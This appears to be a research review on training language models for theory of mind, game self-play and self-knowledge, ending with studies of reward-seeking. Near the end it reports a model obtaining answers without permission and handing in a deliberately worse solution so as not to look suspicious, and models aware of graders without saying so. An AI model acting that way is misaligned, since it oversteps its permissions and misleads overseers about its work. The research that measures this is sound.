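The supervised model neither learned from rewards nor wrote out any reasoning, so comparing it with a model that did both can't separate the two effects. The two kinds of reinforcement learning differ only in whether the model writes out its reasoning, which seems to add 10.4 points on OpenToM and 2.9 on ToMATO.

More than half of the difference on OpenToM comes from one of its seven question types, which asks whether a character would have a positive, neutral or negative attitude to what someone else did. For example, Matthew loves bananas and wants them within easy reach, and the model is asked what his attitude would be to someone moving them away. The model trained to reason scored 76% on these questions. Without reasoning, it scored 36%, the same as before training and close to the 33% expected from guessing.

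Yet supervised training reached 65% on the same questions, also without written reasoning. The model could therefore learn to answer many of them directly, but reinforcement learning without reasoning failed to teach it to do so. The model may have given the same short answer in all eight of its responses, which would then have earned the same reward and left it nothing to learn from. Writing out reasoning makes the responses more varied, so it may help the model to learn as well as to answer. Supervised training on examples of good reasoning would also be a useful comparison. Zhong and colleagues left this out because somebody would have to write the examples, which would give that model more help than the others had.

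Some evidence suggests that the written reasoning is sound. When the researchers gave the untrained model the trained model's reasoning with the final answers removed, the untrained model's accuracy rose from 46.4% to 74.7% on OpenToM and from 67.5% to 82.0% on ToMATO. The reasoning therefore usually led towards the right answer, unlike the fragments that the smallest models of Lu and colleagues produced. This doesn't show that each step was valid, because reasoning can give away an answer before the last line. Lu and colleagues found a similar benefit from the reasoning of one of their 7-billion-parameter models, even though they had trained it on the flawed datasets. A larger model may thus learn to write useful reasoning where a smaller one learns only a rule.

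### How far the training carries over

In another experiment, Zhong and colleagues trained only on first-order questions and tested on second-order ones. On OpenToM, the untrained model scored 45.7%, supervised training raised this to 65.3%, and reinforcement learning with reasoning raised it to 74.3%. On ToMATO, the three scores were 62.2%, 81.7% and 84.8%. Reinforcement learning beat supervised training by 9 points on OpenToM and about 3 on ToMATO, but supervised training alone achieved most of the improvement on both datasets.

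That improvement need not involve nested reasoning. In one of the OpenToM stories that Zhong and colleagues discuss, Sergio moves a banana while Joseph watches, and the question is whether Joseph thinks that Sergio thinks the banana is still in its original place. The answer is no, and it would still be no if the question were only about what Sergio thinks. Another of their second-order examples has the same structure. If many questions are like this, a model could do well on them by getting better at first-order questions and ignoring the person in Joseph's role. You et al. did not audit OpenToM or ToMATO, so we don't know how common these questions are.

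The researchers used language models to move the OpenToM stories from a household to a hospital, a museum and an airport without changing their logic. The model trained to reason averaged 88.2% on the new versions, only 0.9 points lower than before, while the model given supervised training lost 7.1 points. Because the logic stayed the same, this tests whether a model can handle new places and objects rather than new kinds of situation.

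The most demanding test was to train on OpenToM and evaluate on other datasets. Accuracy on ToMATO rose from 67.5% to 70.4% after reinforcement learning with reasoning, but fell to 56.8% after supervised training. On ExploreToM, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 62.0% to 71.0%. This gain is larger but harder to interpret, because two simple rules score 87% on ExploreToM.

By this measure, the two studies' results are closer than their conclusions suggest. In Zhong and colleagues' study, training on one dataset improved results by 2.9 points on a different dataset that has no known shortcuts. The best of Sarangi and Salam's seven copies improved by 2.6 points. The large gains that Zhong and colleagues report are mostly from training and testing on the same dataset, with the same kinds of story in both.

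The quality of the stories still seems to matter. When Zhong and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on ExploreToM with written-out reasoning, its accuracy reached 94.3% on ExploreToM but fell from 43.6% to 35.3% on Hi-ToM. Sarangi and Salam had found a similar fall, from 44.4% to 37.1%. Training on flawed stories can therefore make a model worse at other stories, even with the training method that worked well elsewhere. The two studies also differed in other ways, such as the number of examples and the size of each learning step, and nobody has varied these separately.

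Both groups used the same model, so its size does not explain their disagreement, although Sarangi and Salam blame small models in their title. Zhong and colleagues even got good results on OpenToM with a 3-billion-parameter model. A much larger model might transfer more from the same stories, but none of these training experiments used one.

### Beliefs and intentions

Zhong and colleagues found that questions about intentions were much less prone to shortcuts than questions about beliefs. If a question asks where someone thinks an object is, the answer is in the story, and following a few movements is often enough to find it. A question about why someone did something usually requires knowledge that the story doesn't state. Opening a fridge at home suggests that someone is hungry, but in a hospital they may be looking for medicine.

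This finding rests on eight datasets that differ in many other ways. OpenToM contains many location questions and still passed the audit, so belief questions don't always have shortcuts. The difference is still plausible, and it matters for reasoning about goals because most story training rewards a model for tracking what people have seen. A model can become very good at this without getting better at working out what people want.

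On ToMATO, training with reasoning beat supervised training by 3.6 points on questions about intentions, 3.3 on desires, 2.8 on knowledge and 1.3 on beliefs, and did 1.2 points worse on emotions. The differences are small, but they suggest that the method is at least as useful for goals as for beliefs.

### From a belief to an action

A model may identify what a person believes and still predict the wrong action. Suppose a sealed carton of milk has gone sour, and a customer takes it off the shelf. Most models can identify that the customer doesn't know the milk is sour, but many then predict that the customer will put it back, as if the customer did know.

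In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B was right 99.4% of the time about what a character knew, but only 28.9% of the time about what the character would do. Guessing between the two options would have given 50%, so the model was making a systematic mistake. Reminding it of the character's mental state before it answered raised its accuracy to 63.2%, so it had much of the knowledge it needed but did not apply it. *SimpleToM* (2024), which introduced the stories used in this test, reports that GPT-5 and several other large models also did at least 30% worse at predicting behaviour than at identifying mental states.

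*Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Sagimbayeva et al., 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train language models to reason about characters' beliefs and actions. In one example, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer's latte, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk while she is busy. Before answering a question about the story, the model has to write one if-then rule that connects the steps in its reasoning. The rule might be that if Noor thinks the oat milk is still in the pitcher, she will make the latte with it. The reward depends on whether the answer is right and whether the response contains a rule in the required form.

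Across four datasets and models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, this training gave an average accuracy of 74.2%, compared with 67.0% for reinforcement learning with free-form reasoning. The rules were also about half as long as the free-form reasoning. Supervised training to copy a stronger model's rules gave only 61.4%, less than the 66.7% for supervised training on answers alone, which suggests that a model can learn to write plausible rules without learning to write rules that help.

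The results are less convincing as evidence that writing rules closes the gap between beliefs and actions. Of the four datasets, the researchers chose only BigToM to test the step from beliefs to actions, and writing rules helped the larger models very little there. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 92.8% to 93.1%, although the high starting score left little room to improve. The biggest gains came on Hi-ToM and ToMi, which both failed the audit by Zhong and colleagues. The free-form baseline on Hi-ToM may also have been weak. It reached 46.1% with the 7-billion-parameter model, while Sarangi and Salam reached about 83% with the same model and similar rewards, as did Lu and colleagues. Oh and colleagues note that their reward doesn't check whether a rule is true or whether the model uses it, and that the benefit may come from the short, fixed format.

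Training a model to act could be a better way to connect the two abilities. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) describes small language models trained in six negotiation and coordination environments. Some also learned from examples in which a negotiator infers the other side's state of mind, acts, and anticipates the response. These examples improved both the models' negotiation and their scores on theory-of-mind tests. Of the skills involved, predicting the other side's next action was most closely associated with negotiating well.

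### Current models and what they already knew

The strongest models no longer have trouble with simple false-belief stories. In an experiment published in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence*, models were given an object's true location and estimated the probability that a character who didn't know it would look in each container. In every condition, GPT-5 assigned about 100% to the container that matched the character's belief. GPT-4o, an older model, assigned it only 43% in one condition.

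Deeply nested questions remain difficult when every layer depends on a different event. You et al. found that letting four frontier models reason at length before answering, without special training on stories, raised their average accuracy on fourth-order questions from 20.0% to about 60%. But Hi-ToM scores still overstate the models' ability. With ordinary written-out reasoning, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 79.8% on Hi-ToM and 59.6% on the new questions, though the new questions also go one order deeper.

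These results don't show where the ability came from. Sarangi and Salam used as few as 900 training examples, and Lu and colleagues found that their supervised results held with 800. A model seems unlikely to learn the whole idea of a false belief from so few stories. More likely, the training brought out and improved something the model had already learned from human text. Wang and Wang's small network started without any such text, so it is a better test of what stories alone can teach, but the stories it was trained on were much simpler.

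What the models learned from text may not be specific to minds either. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) examined the components of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a larger relative of the model in the training studies. They found one group that tracks whether a representation differs from the current state of the world, and another that retrieves the answer. The same approach works for out-of-date photographs, which have no beliefs. A photograph of the pear in the red box still shows it there after Ann moves the pear. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model also has mechanisms specific to beliefs.

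Their finding suggests that future training studies could include a control copy of the model trained on equally complicated stories about old photographs and maps. If this copy improved as much on questions about people's beliefs as a copy trained on belief stories, the training would mainly have taught both to keep track of outdated information. Questions about intentions should separate the copies more clearly, because an old photograph can show the pear in the wrong place but has no intentions.

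## Whether small games improve reasoning elsewhere

Training on stories about beliefs mostly improved answers to similar stories, with some transfer from first-order to second-order questions. Games might teach something broader, because a player has to plan, handle uncertainty and respond to an opponent. Several groups have trained language models on small games and tested them on mathematics, science and unfamiliar games. Scores on these tests rise, but few of the tests involve anyone's goals.

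### Self-play in three games

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained language models by self-play, with one model playing both sides. They used three text games:

- TicTacToe, where both players see the whole board.
- Kuhn Poker, which has only three cards. Each player gets one and can bet, call or fold without seeing the other's.
- Simple Negotiation, where two players trade resources such as wheat and wood that are worth different amounts to each of them.

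The model writes out its reasoning before each move. It gets no reward until the game ends, when the winner receives 1 and the loser −1, or both receive 0 for a draw.

Some roles are easier than others. The first player in TicTacToe has an advantage, so a win from that side is weaker evidence of good play. The method therefore keeps a running average b of the rewards for each role in each game, and the model learns from the difference between its reward R and that average:

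A = R − b

Suppose the first player wins 60% of games and loses the rest, so its average reward is 0.2 and the second player's is −0.2. A win then counts as 0.8 for the first player and 1.2 for the second.

Without these separate averages, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing within 200 training steps, and the model answered with only a move, such as "bet". Its accuracy on mathematics fell from 35% to 12% at about the same time. This fits the idea that games improve mathematics through written reasoning, although the unstable training could also have damaged the reasoning and the mathematics separately.

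The table shows average scores for Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model that had only been pretrained. Six of the eight benchmarks test mathematics, and the other two cover science and other academic subjects.

| Training | Average on eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0% |
| Imitating 25,000 winning games by a larger model | 39.7% |
| Self-play, Simple Negotiation only | 40.0% |
| Self-play, TicTacToe only | 41.3% |
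| Self-play, Kuhn Poker only | 43.4% |
| Self-play, all three games | 44.5% |
| Kuhn Poker against a fixed Mistral model | 29.6% |
| Kuhn Poker against a fixed Gemini model | 33.4% |

The advantage of self-play over imitation held across three random seeds, and doubling the number of games to imitate made no difference. Training against a fixed opponent left the model slightly worse than it was before training, even though its win rate against the Gemini model rose from 0% to 62.5%. Liu and colleagues conclude that an opponent that keeps improving forces the model to develop general reasoning, while a fixed one lets it exploit particular weaknesses.

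*MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also found that training against a fixed expert can go wrong. A model trained this way on Kuhn Poker scored zero in every game other than poker, possibly because it no longer produced valid moves. But *GIFT* (2026) reports that the choice of opponent had a large effect on performance in the training game and relatively little on general benchmarks. It compared two outside models as opponents, so it doesn't test self-play.

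### Winning and reading an opponent

To find out what had carried over, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 look for recurring patterns in 290 poker games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. GPT-4.1 found three. Late in training, the model being trained worked case by case in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of the games and 28% of the solutions, and looked for regularities in 35% of the games and 45% of the solutions. Liu and colleagues call these figures transfer rates, but a pattern that appears in both didn't necessarily come from the games, since many mathematics problems require working through cases anyway.

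None of these patterns is reasoning about goals. In one poker example, the model does suspect its opponent of bluffing after seeing them win twice with a king. But the matching mathematics example is noticing that three consecutive integers always add up to a multiple of three, so the pattern the two share isn't reasoning about an opponent.

The games also give the model little reason to infer goals. In TicTacToe and poker, the model knows from the rules that the opponent wants to win. Only Simple Negotiation hides what the other player wants, and training on it alone brought the smallest gain of the three. But a mathematics problem involves nobody whose goals the model could infer, so this result isn't evidence that goal inference fails to transfer.

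Some of the games that Liu and colleagues left out of training are a better test. In Truth and Deception, one player knows which of several statements is true and tries to mislead the other, who asks questions to identify it. In Pig Dice, a player decides when to stop rolling, and reading the opponent matters much less. The table shows win rates against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

| Model | Truth and Deception | Pig Dice |
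|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 49.6% | 0.2% |
| Trained on TicTacToe | 79.9% | 97.6% |
| Trained on Kuhn Poker | 81.6% | 98.8% |
| Trained on Simple Negotiation | 82.8% | 98.6% |
| Trained on all three | 84.0% | 99.8% |
| Instruction-tuned model, no self-play | 75.5% | 97.6% |

TicTacToe has no hidden information or conversation, yet training on it produced most of the improvement in Truth and Deception. Ordinary instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, produced nearly as much. The untrained model scored 0.2% in Pig Dice, which suggests that it could hardly play, perhaps because it rarely gave valid moves. Much of the gain in Truth and Deception may likewise come from learning to follow the rules and keep to the task.

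When the three specialist models played Truth and Deception against each other, the negotiation model won 55.8% of its games, the TicTacToe model 48.7% and the poker model 45.4%. This is the best sign in the study that practice with hidden preferences helps a model read an opponent. But the differences are small, and the poker model did worst even though poker involves bluffing.

Yuan and colleagues looked for social skills more directly. Besides TicTacToe and Kuhn Poker, they trained Qwen3-4B on a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and have to interpret hints. In one game, the model reasoned about whether a teammate's hint meant that it should play a particular card. In a later test, it worked on a problem with another copy of itself. When the copy gave an answer but left out the word that ends the conversation, the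 model's reasoning raised the possibility that the copy was unsure. These are inferences about intentions and beliefs, but they are two selected examples, and the model might have made similar ones without training on the games.

The scores provide some support. When copies of the model debated each other, training on all three games raised the average over seven benchmarks from 72.5% to 76.0%. When copies cooperated, it rose from 79.1% to 82.2%. Yuan and colleagues' model beat a SPIRAL model in both settings but did slightly worse than it when working alone, as we would expect if the model had learned something about working with others. Failures such as ignoring a partner's input also became less common. But the model trained only on Hanabi and the one trained only on poker both averaged 81.5% in the cooperative setting, so the benefit did not depend on training with a teammate. The most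 striking gain was 10 points on AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, which is equivalent to solving three more problems.

Play can also improve without better knowledge of the opponent. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) tested this with a hide-and-seek game in which two players each choose one of two actions. The seeker gains a point if the actions match and loses one otherwise, and the hider's scoring is reversed. The opponents were programs that calculate beliefs about the other player, so the researchers knew each opponent's exact beliefs.

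In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B was trained on good moves from recorded games. Against an opponent that models how others learn, its total score over 50 rounds rose by 15.8 points to +2.3 as the seeker and by 13.2 points to −1.2 as the hider. A version that also wrote down its analysis of the opponent improved in both roles too, but on six short game histories, its estimates of what the opponent expected were less accurate than always answering 50%. When GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, was given the opponent's true beliefs, its rate of choosing the best action rose from 66.7% to 96.3%, so it could use the beliefs well but had trouble inferring them. These models did not learn by self-play, but the experiment shows why a higher win rate in SPIRAL's games is weak evidence of a better model of the opponent.

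### New abilities or old ones

Training on games, like training on stories, might mostly bring out abilities that a language model had already learned from human text. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems but rewarded its responses at random. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when they rewarded correct answers and 24.1 when they rewarded only certain wrong ones. Random and wrong rewards brought little or no improvement for Llama and OLMo models, and often made them worse.

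A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so the ability must have come from somewhere else. Shao and colleagues noticed that the Qwen model often reasons by writing Python code, which it cannot run. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when they included code and 28.0% otherwise. Training raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%, whatever the reward was.

The revised version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes this to clipping, a limit on how much one update can change the probability of a choice. With a limit of 20%, a word's probability can rise from 10% to only 12% before the limit applies. A word at 90% would reach the limit only at 108%, which is impossible, so the limit restrains increases only for unlikely choices. Even random rewards can therefore strengthen what the model already tends to do. SPIRAL's training also used a limit of 20%.

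Other researchers dispute this explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization* (2025) reproduced the gains for Qwen and argues that the model had seen the test problems in pretraining. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, while a Llama model could reconstruct 3.8%. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2026) replies that spurious rewards can help even without contamination. *Checking the Checkers* also says that the effect of clipping may be too small to explain the gains, and treats the question as open.

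This matters for SPIRAL because its largest gains are for Qwen3 models, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found the same signs of contamination in Qwen3-8B. Playing poker might make a model better at producing answers to mathematics problems that it has already memorised, even though the game can't teach it those answers. Liu and colleagues reply that uninformative rewards could not explain the gains, because their model collapsed when trained against an opponent that moved at random. But the rewards from playing a random opponent are still informative, since a sensible player beats it more often than a careless one does. A closer control would be to keep self-play but choose the winner at random.

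The gains also depended on how much training a model had already had. Self-play added 8.0 to 10.5 points for three models that had not been instruction-tuned, but only one to two points for three that had already been trained further to follow instructions or reason. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in the second group, rose from 23.9% to 25.9%. Its small gain may have less to do with its family than with its earlier training, since Octothinker-8B-Base, also from the Llama family, was in the first group. Self-play seems to teach much of what ordinary further training teaches. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems alone brought Qwen3-4B-Base to 46.0%, and adding self-play afterwards raised this only to 47.9%.

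Part of the overlap could come from where a model writes its answer. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. The trained models put more of their answers in a special box, which many scoring programs check first. When Lyu scored the same responses with a program that also read answers in the text, 82% of the improvement on multiple-choice questions outside mathematics disappeared. That figure comes from four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, and the effect almost vanished in a pair with 32 billion parameters.

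Lyu did not test SPIRAL, whose models also learn to put their moves in a box. Some of SPIRAL's gains of about 10 points on the two academic benchmarks could therefore come from learning the answer format. This is less likely for mathematics, because the models in Lyu's study already boxed almost all their mathematics answers before training.

### Three ways to get more from games

SPIRAL rewards winning regardless of how the model reasoned. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, added scores from GPT-4 for the quality of the reasoning. They replaced the difference A with

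A′ = A × φ + 0.2 × ψ

where φ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how abstract and well structured the reasoning is, while ψ runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether it develops over the game. If A is 0.8, a win with fully abstract but static reasoning (φ = 1, ψ = −1) counts as 0.6. A win with reasoning tied to the game that develops well (φ = 0, ψ = 1) counts as only 0.2.

This method scored 76% on MATH-500, 5 points more than SPIRAL, and 60% on the AMC-23 competition. The untrained model scored 50% on AMC-23, and SPIRAL scored 45% in Feng and colleagues' run. AMC-23 has 40 problems, so SPIRAL got just two fewer right than the untrained model, but this shows that SPIRAL's gains don't appear on every benchmark in every run.

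The scoring may even discourage reasoning about opponents. As an example of reasoning that deserves a φ of about 0, Feng and colleagues give folding because the opponent's bet "usually indicates strength", which is a crude attempt to read another player. Adapting to the opponent counts towards ψ, but it has the smallest weight of ψ's three parts. The method is designed to improve mathematics, so its designers have little reason to preserve what a model learns about other players.

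Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, trained separate networks, rather than the language model, to play four board games, including Connect4. For each position, a program turned the network's search into text that compared its chosen move with an alternative and a likely reply. A copy of the language model that could see this text then guided the model's own responses. Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.1% to 36.6%, and its win rate on 15 unfamiliar games rose from 15% to 45%.

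Search accounts for only a small part of this improvement. When a simple rule-following program provided the explanations, the model still scored 33.9% in mathematics and won 35% of the unfamiliar games. Llama-3.1-8B did not improve in mathematics with either source of explanations.

Molfetta and colleagues measured Qwen3-4B-Base at 56.4% on MATH-500 before training and 74.0% after. Liu and colleagues measured the same model at 73.4% before training. Much of the apparent gain could therefore depend on how well the test setup elicits the untrained model's abilities.

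*GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) expanded SPIRAL's three games to 29 families with hundreds of variants. A language model wrote the new games inside fixed templates, and a second model implemented each one independently to check that the code matched the rules. Qwen3-4B-Base learned to imitate games that Qwen3-32B had played against itself, then improved through its own self-play.

| Training of Qwen3-4B-Base | Average on 13 benchmarks |
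|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| Imitation, moves only, without the reasoning | 28.8% |
| Imitation on SPIRAL's three games | 60.6% |
| Imitation on problems that are not games | 60.8% |
| Imitation on the 29 families | 62.5% |
| Imitation on the 29 families, then self-play | 64.9% |

Training on moves alone kept the boxed format but made the model much worse, so the format can't explain the gains by itself. However, this training may also have taught the model to stop reasoning, which could account for some of the drop.

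Training on puzzles and mathematics with no opponent helped nearly as much as training on the 29 families of games, which suggests that most of the gain came from imitating the larger model's written reasoning. The games still helped more, by 1.7 points, even though nobody had to supply correct answers for them. Mistral-Nemo, however, scored 5.8 points higher after training on the other problems than after training on the games.

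Imitating play in the 29 game families raised scores by 28.5 points on logical reasoning and 18.9 on tracking objects and positions, but by only 13.2 on mathematics and 6.7 on knowledge. Li and colleagues point out that the games exercise deduction and tracking most. None of the 13 benchmarks requires inferring what somebody wants. The closest is Web of Lies, a puzzle about who is telling the truth, but a model can solve it by following a chain of true and false statements without considering why anyone would lie.

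### Agents trained without language

Agents that learn from scratch have no prior knowledge from text that could explain their results. DeepMind's XLand project (2021) trained agents in a simulated 3D world on 3.4 million generated tasks, after which they could play unfamiliar games such as hide and seek. Its successor, AdA (2023), kept its memory across several attempts at a task and could discover hidden rules by experiment, such as which objects combine into new ones, about as quickly as people did. Kinetix (2025) trained an agent on tens of millions of generated two-dimensional physics puzzles, and the agent solved some puzzles designed by people that it had not practised.

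These results are good evidence that a large family of simple tasks can teach skills that work beyond the training tasks. They fit Ngo's easy paths hypothesis better than results from single games such as Go do, although the test tasks came from the same simulated worlds as the training tasks. GameSmith found that language models also benefit from varied training. With the amount of training data held constant, the average score rose from 59.1% with four families of games to 63.5% with 23. In Molfetta and colleagues' work, the average mathematics score rose from 36.6% to 39.2% when they trained on games with varied rules.

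These projects mostly vary the tasks, however. XLand and AdA gave the agent its goal as an input, and every Kinetix puzzle has the same goal, which is to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching a red one. An agent learns to work out how a new world behaves, but training gives it little reason to infer its own goal. XLand did include other players with their own goals, but an agent could score well at hide and seek by running away from whoever approaches, without inferring the seeker's goal.

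GameSmith's templates would allow a more direct test. One produces negotiation games in which each player's preferences are private, and another produces board games with nothing hidden. Researchers could train one copy of a model on each kind of game for the same amount of time, then have both copies negotiate with partners whose preferences and bargaining styles neither has encountered. If the copy trained on negotiation were better at predicting which offers a partner would accept, including offers unlike any the partner had made, it would probably have learned something about inferring goals.

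## Whether models know their own objectives and model their grader

A negotiation with hidden preferences tests whether a model can work out its partner's goals, but not whether it knows its own. To test that, researchers can train a language model to prefer something, ask what it prefers and compare the answer with its choices. They couldn't do this with the agent that collected blue objects, because it could only output moves. Researchers can also change a language model's beliefs about the program that grades its work and see whether its behaviour changes to match.

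### Reporting a trained preference

In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on narrow habits that the training examples showed but never described. Some models learned to choose the riskier of several options in questions about money, and others to write code with security flaws. The researchers then asked the models about themselves in new conversations. Models trained on risky choices rated themselves as more willing to take risks than models trained on safe choices did, and a model trained on insecure code said that its code was insecure.

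"Likes risk" is a coarse description. Plunkett, Reddy and Morris (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked for numbers. They trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to choose between things such as flats or holidays according to randomly generated preferences. Each preference gives a weight w to every attribute x of an option, and the model should pick the option with the highest total:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

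Suppose flat A scores 8 for light and 3 for quiet, and flat B scores 5 and 7. With weights of 0.7 for light and 0.3 for quiet, A gets 6.5 and B gets 5.6, so the model should choose A. With equal weights, it should choose B, by 6 to 5.5. The training data contain only the choices, but after training the models could report the weights with some accuracy.

Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to explain their choices, which made the reports more accurate. The improvement carried over, at least to some degree, to other complex decisions, including ones the models had not learned through fine-tuning. This is evidence that a model can learn self-report on simple choices and use it elsewhere. But the training data was unusual, because the researchers could reward or correct a report only if they knew the right answer, and they knew it because they had planted the preference. Training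 that rewards only good choices does not teach a model to explain them accurately.

### How a model could get its own preferences right

A model can describe its preference correctly without having any access to it. If it has just made ten risky bets in a conversation, it can read them and infer that it prefers risk, as any observer could. Asking in a new conversation removes that evidence, but the model might still imagine a few bets, predict what it would choose and infer its preference from those predictions, which would be inverse planning applied to itself.

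Training might also change a model's choices and its self-description together. Human text contains many people who take big risks and call themselves bold, so training a model to take risks could make everything it writes more like the writing of such people, including its answers about itself, even if those answers don't depend on how it chooses. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) fits this account fairly well. It reports that a very small update to a model's weights is enough to produce an accurate self-description, and that adding a single pattern to the model's activity reproduces most of the effect. This explanation is less likely for Plunkett and colleagues' results, because the importance of each attribute was set at random, and no familiar type of person cares about light 2.3 times as much as quiet.

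*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than a second model can. The researchers trained model A to predict facts about its own answers to hypothetical questions, such as whether it would favour a short-term or a long-term option. As a control, they trained model B on the same record of A's behaviour. If A were only using patterns in that record, B should predict A just as well, but A was better at predicting itself. When further training changed A's behaviour, A's predictions changed too. A's advantage appeared on simple tasks but not on more complicated ones.

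So A has information about itself that B can't get from the record. A may get it by running part of the computation that would produce its answer. This would let A predict what it is about to do, but not identify the goal it is pursuing. An agent in the yellow-line mazes could have predicted every move it made in training without knowing that it was tracking green light.

A language model could take a version of that test. Suppose that in every training example, the brightest flats are also on the highest floors, so the choices don't reveal which attribute matters. Researchers would ask the model which attribute it cares about before having it choose between dark flats on high floors and bright flats on low floors. If many models trained with different random seeds split between the two attributes, and each model's report matched its own later choices, the reports would be hard to explain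 as inference from the training data, because every model would have the same data.

Any such test needs questions to which the right answer is no. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes a toy project with 60 training runs of a small model, Qwen3.5-2B. The model rated its own answers, which were mostly about itself, and those ratings were its reward. Before training, it always identified itself correctly and denied having feelings. After training, some copies identified themselves as Llama-3, a model from another company, and many claimed to have feelings or to be conscious. Many also tended to answer yes to any question. Answers within each run were largely consistent, so consistency is not a good sign of accuracy.

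### A goal that a model may misreport

Reward-seeking means acting on beliefs about what a grader will reward. It is particularly hard to study by asking a model about its goals, because a reward-seeking model may give whatever answer it expects to score well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model decided to side with users over graders because it expected graders to reward that choice.

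Reward-seeking differs from reward-hacking, which means earning reward through actions the designers did not intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, illustrates the difference with an agent in a boat-racing game that went round in circles collecting points. The agent was reward-hacking, but it had no concept of a reward process, so it was not reward-seeking. A model that considers cheating on a test but solves the problem properly because it expects the grader to catch cheating is reward-seeking without reward-hacking.

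The distinction matters here because only reward-seeking requires a model of somebody else's goal. The grader is usually a program whose "goal" is the rule it uses to assign reward, but the model still has to represent that rule and act on it. Some models clearly do this at times. Højmark and colleagues tested two checkpoints (saved versions from different stages of training) of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30 to 32% of transcripts and aimed their final action at it in 39 to 42%. Højmark and colleagues also cite an Anthropic report on Claude Mythos in which a model obtained the correct answers without permission and then reasoned about what a checker would infer from its work. It handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

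Models' written reasoning is an unreliable guide to how often they are aware of a grader. According to the same paper, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of this awareness in about 5% of training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. Anthropic also steered Claude Fable 5's internal activity away from its representation of the grader. This changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training, which suggests that the model uses that representation.

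### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues wanted a measure that works across models and does not depend on what a model writes. A reward-seeker and a model that does what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, much as the coin-seeker and the agent that runs right did in CoinRun. The two models should behave differently if they believe that the grader rewards something other than what the developers intend.

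Putting these claims in the prompt didn't work well. They are false and often strange, such as the claim that OpenAI's leadership insists on one way of writing a loop, and models tended to recognise the contrast as a test. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the model on thousands of invented memos, news articles, papers and other documents about a world in which the claim is true. The documents describe what each party prefers but don't show any AI acting on those preferences, because the model might just imitate it.

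Changing only a model's beliefs about the grader gives an ambiguous result, because a model that has read that graders like double quotes may conclude that users like them too, and use them to please users. Early experiments had this problem. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain style, concluded that the leadership must agree, and adopted it.

So the researchers train two copies. One reads that the grader G prefers a style f, such as double quotes, and that another party D, such as users, prefers the opposite. The other copy reads the reverse. If R is the rate at which a copy uses style f, the measure is

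Δ = logit R(G for f, D against) − logit R(G against f, D for), where logit R = ln[R / (1 − R)]

If the copies use double quotes 80% and 30% of the time, Δ is 1.39 − (−0.85), or about 2.2 in favour of the grader. The logarithm makes changes near 0% or 100% count for more. Going from 90% to 99% adds 2.4, compared with 0.4 for going from 50% to 59%.

Δ compares two influences, so a value of zero could mean that the model ignores both parties or that it tries equally hard to please both. A model may also have absorbed the documents without recalling them during the task. Højmark and colleagues found that recall was low in some of their environments, so a small Δ is weaker evidence than a large one.

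To check the method, they trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the measure identified the right party for all three. When the grader was compared with users, the version trained to please the grader changed its style by 81 percentage points in the grader's favour. In three other settings, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to that version rather than the method, since the original model already favoured the grader and the training to please users had been least effective. That is plausible, and the version did move towards users relative to the original model. But it means the sign of Δ can be misleading when a planted goal competes with an older one, and changes in Δ between versions of a model are easier to interpret.

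### Checkpoints of o3

In the main experiment, the researchers made that kind of comparison using four checkpoints that OpenAI supplied from a reinforcement learning run of o3. The run aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three styles of code, six pairs of parties and both directions. They averaged the results over 14 coding tests.

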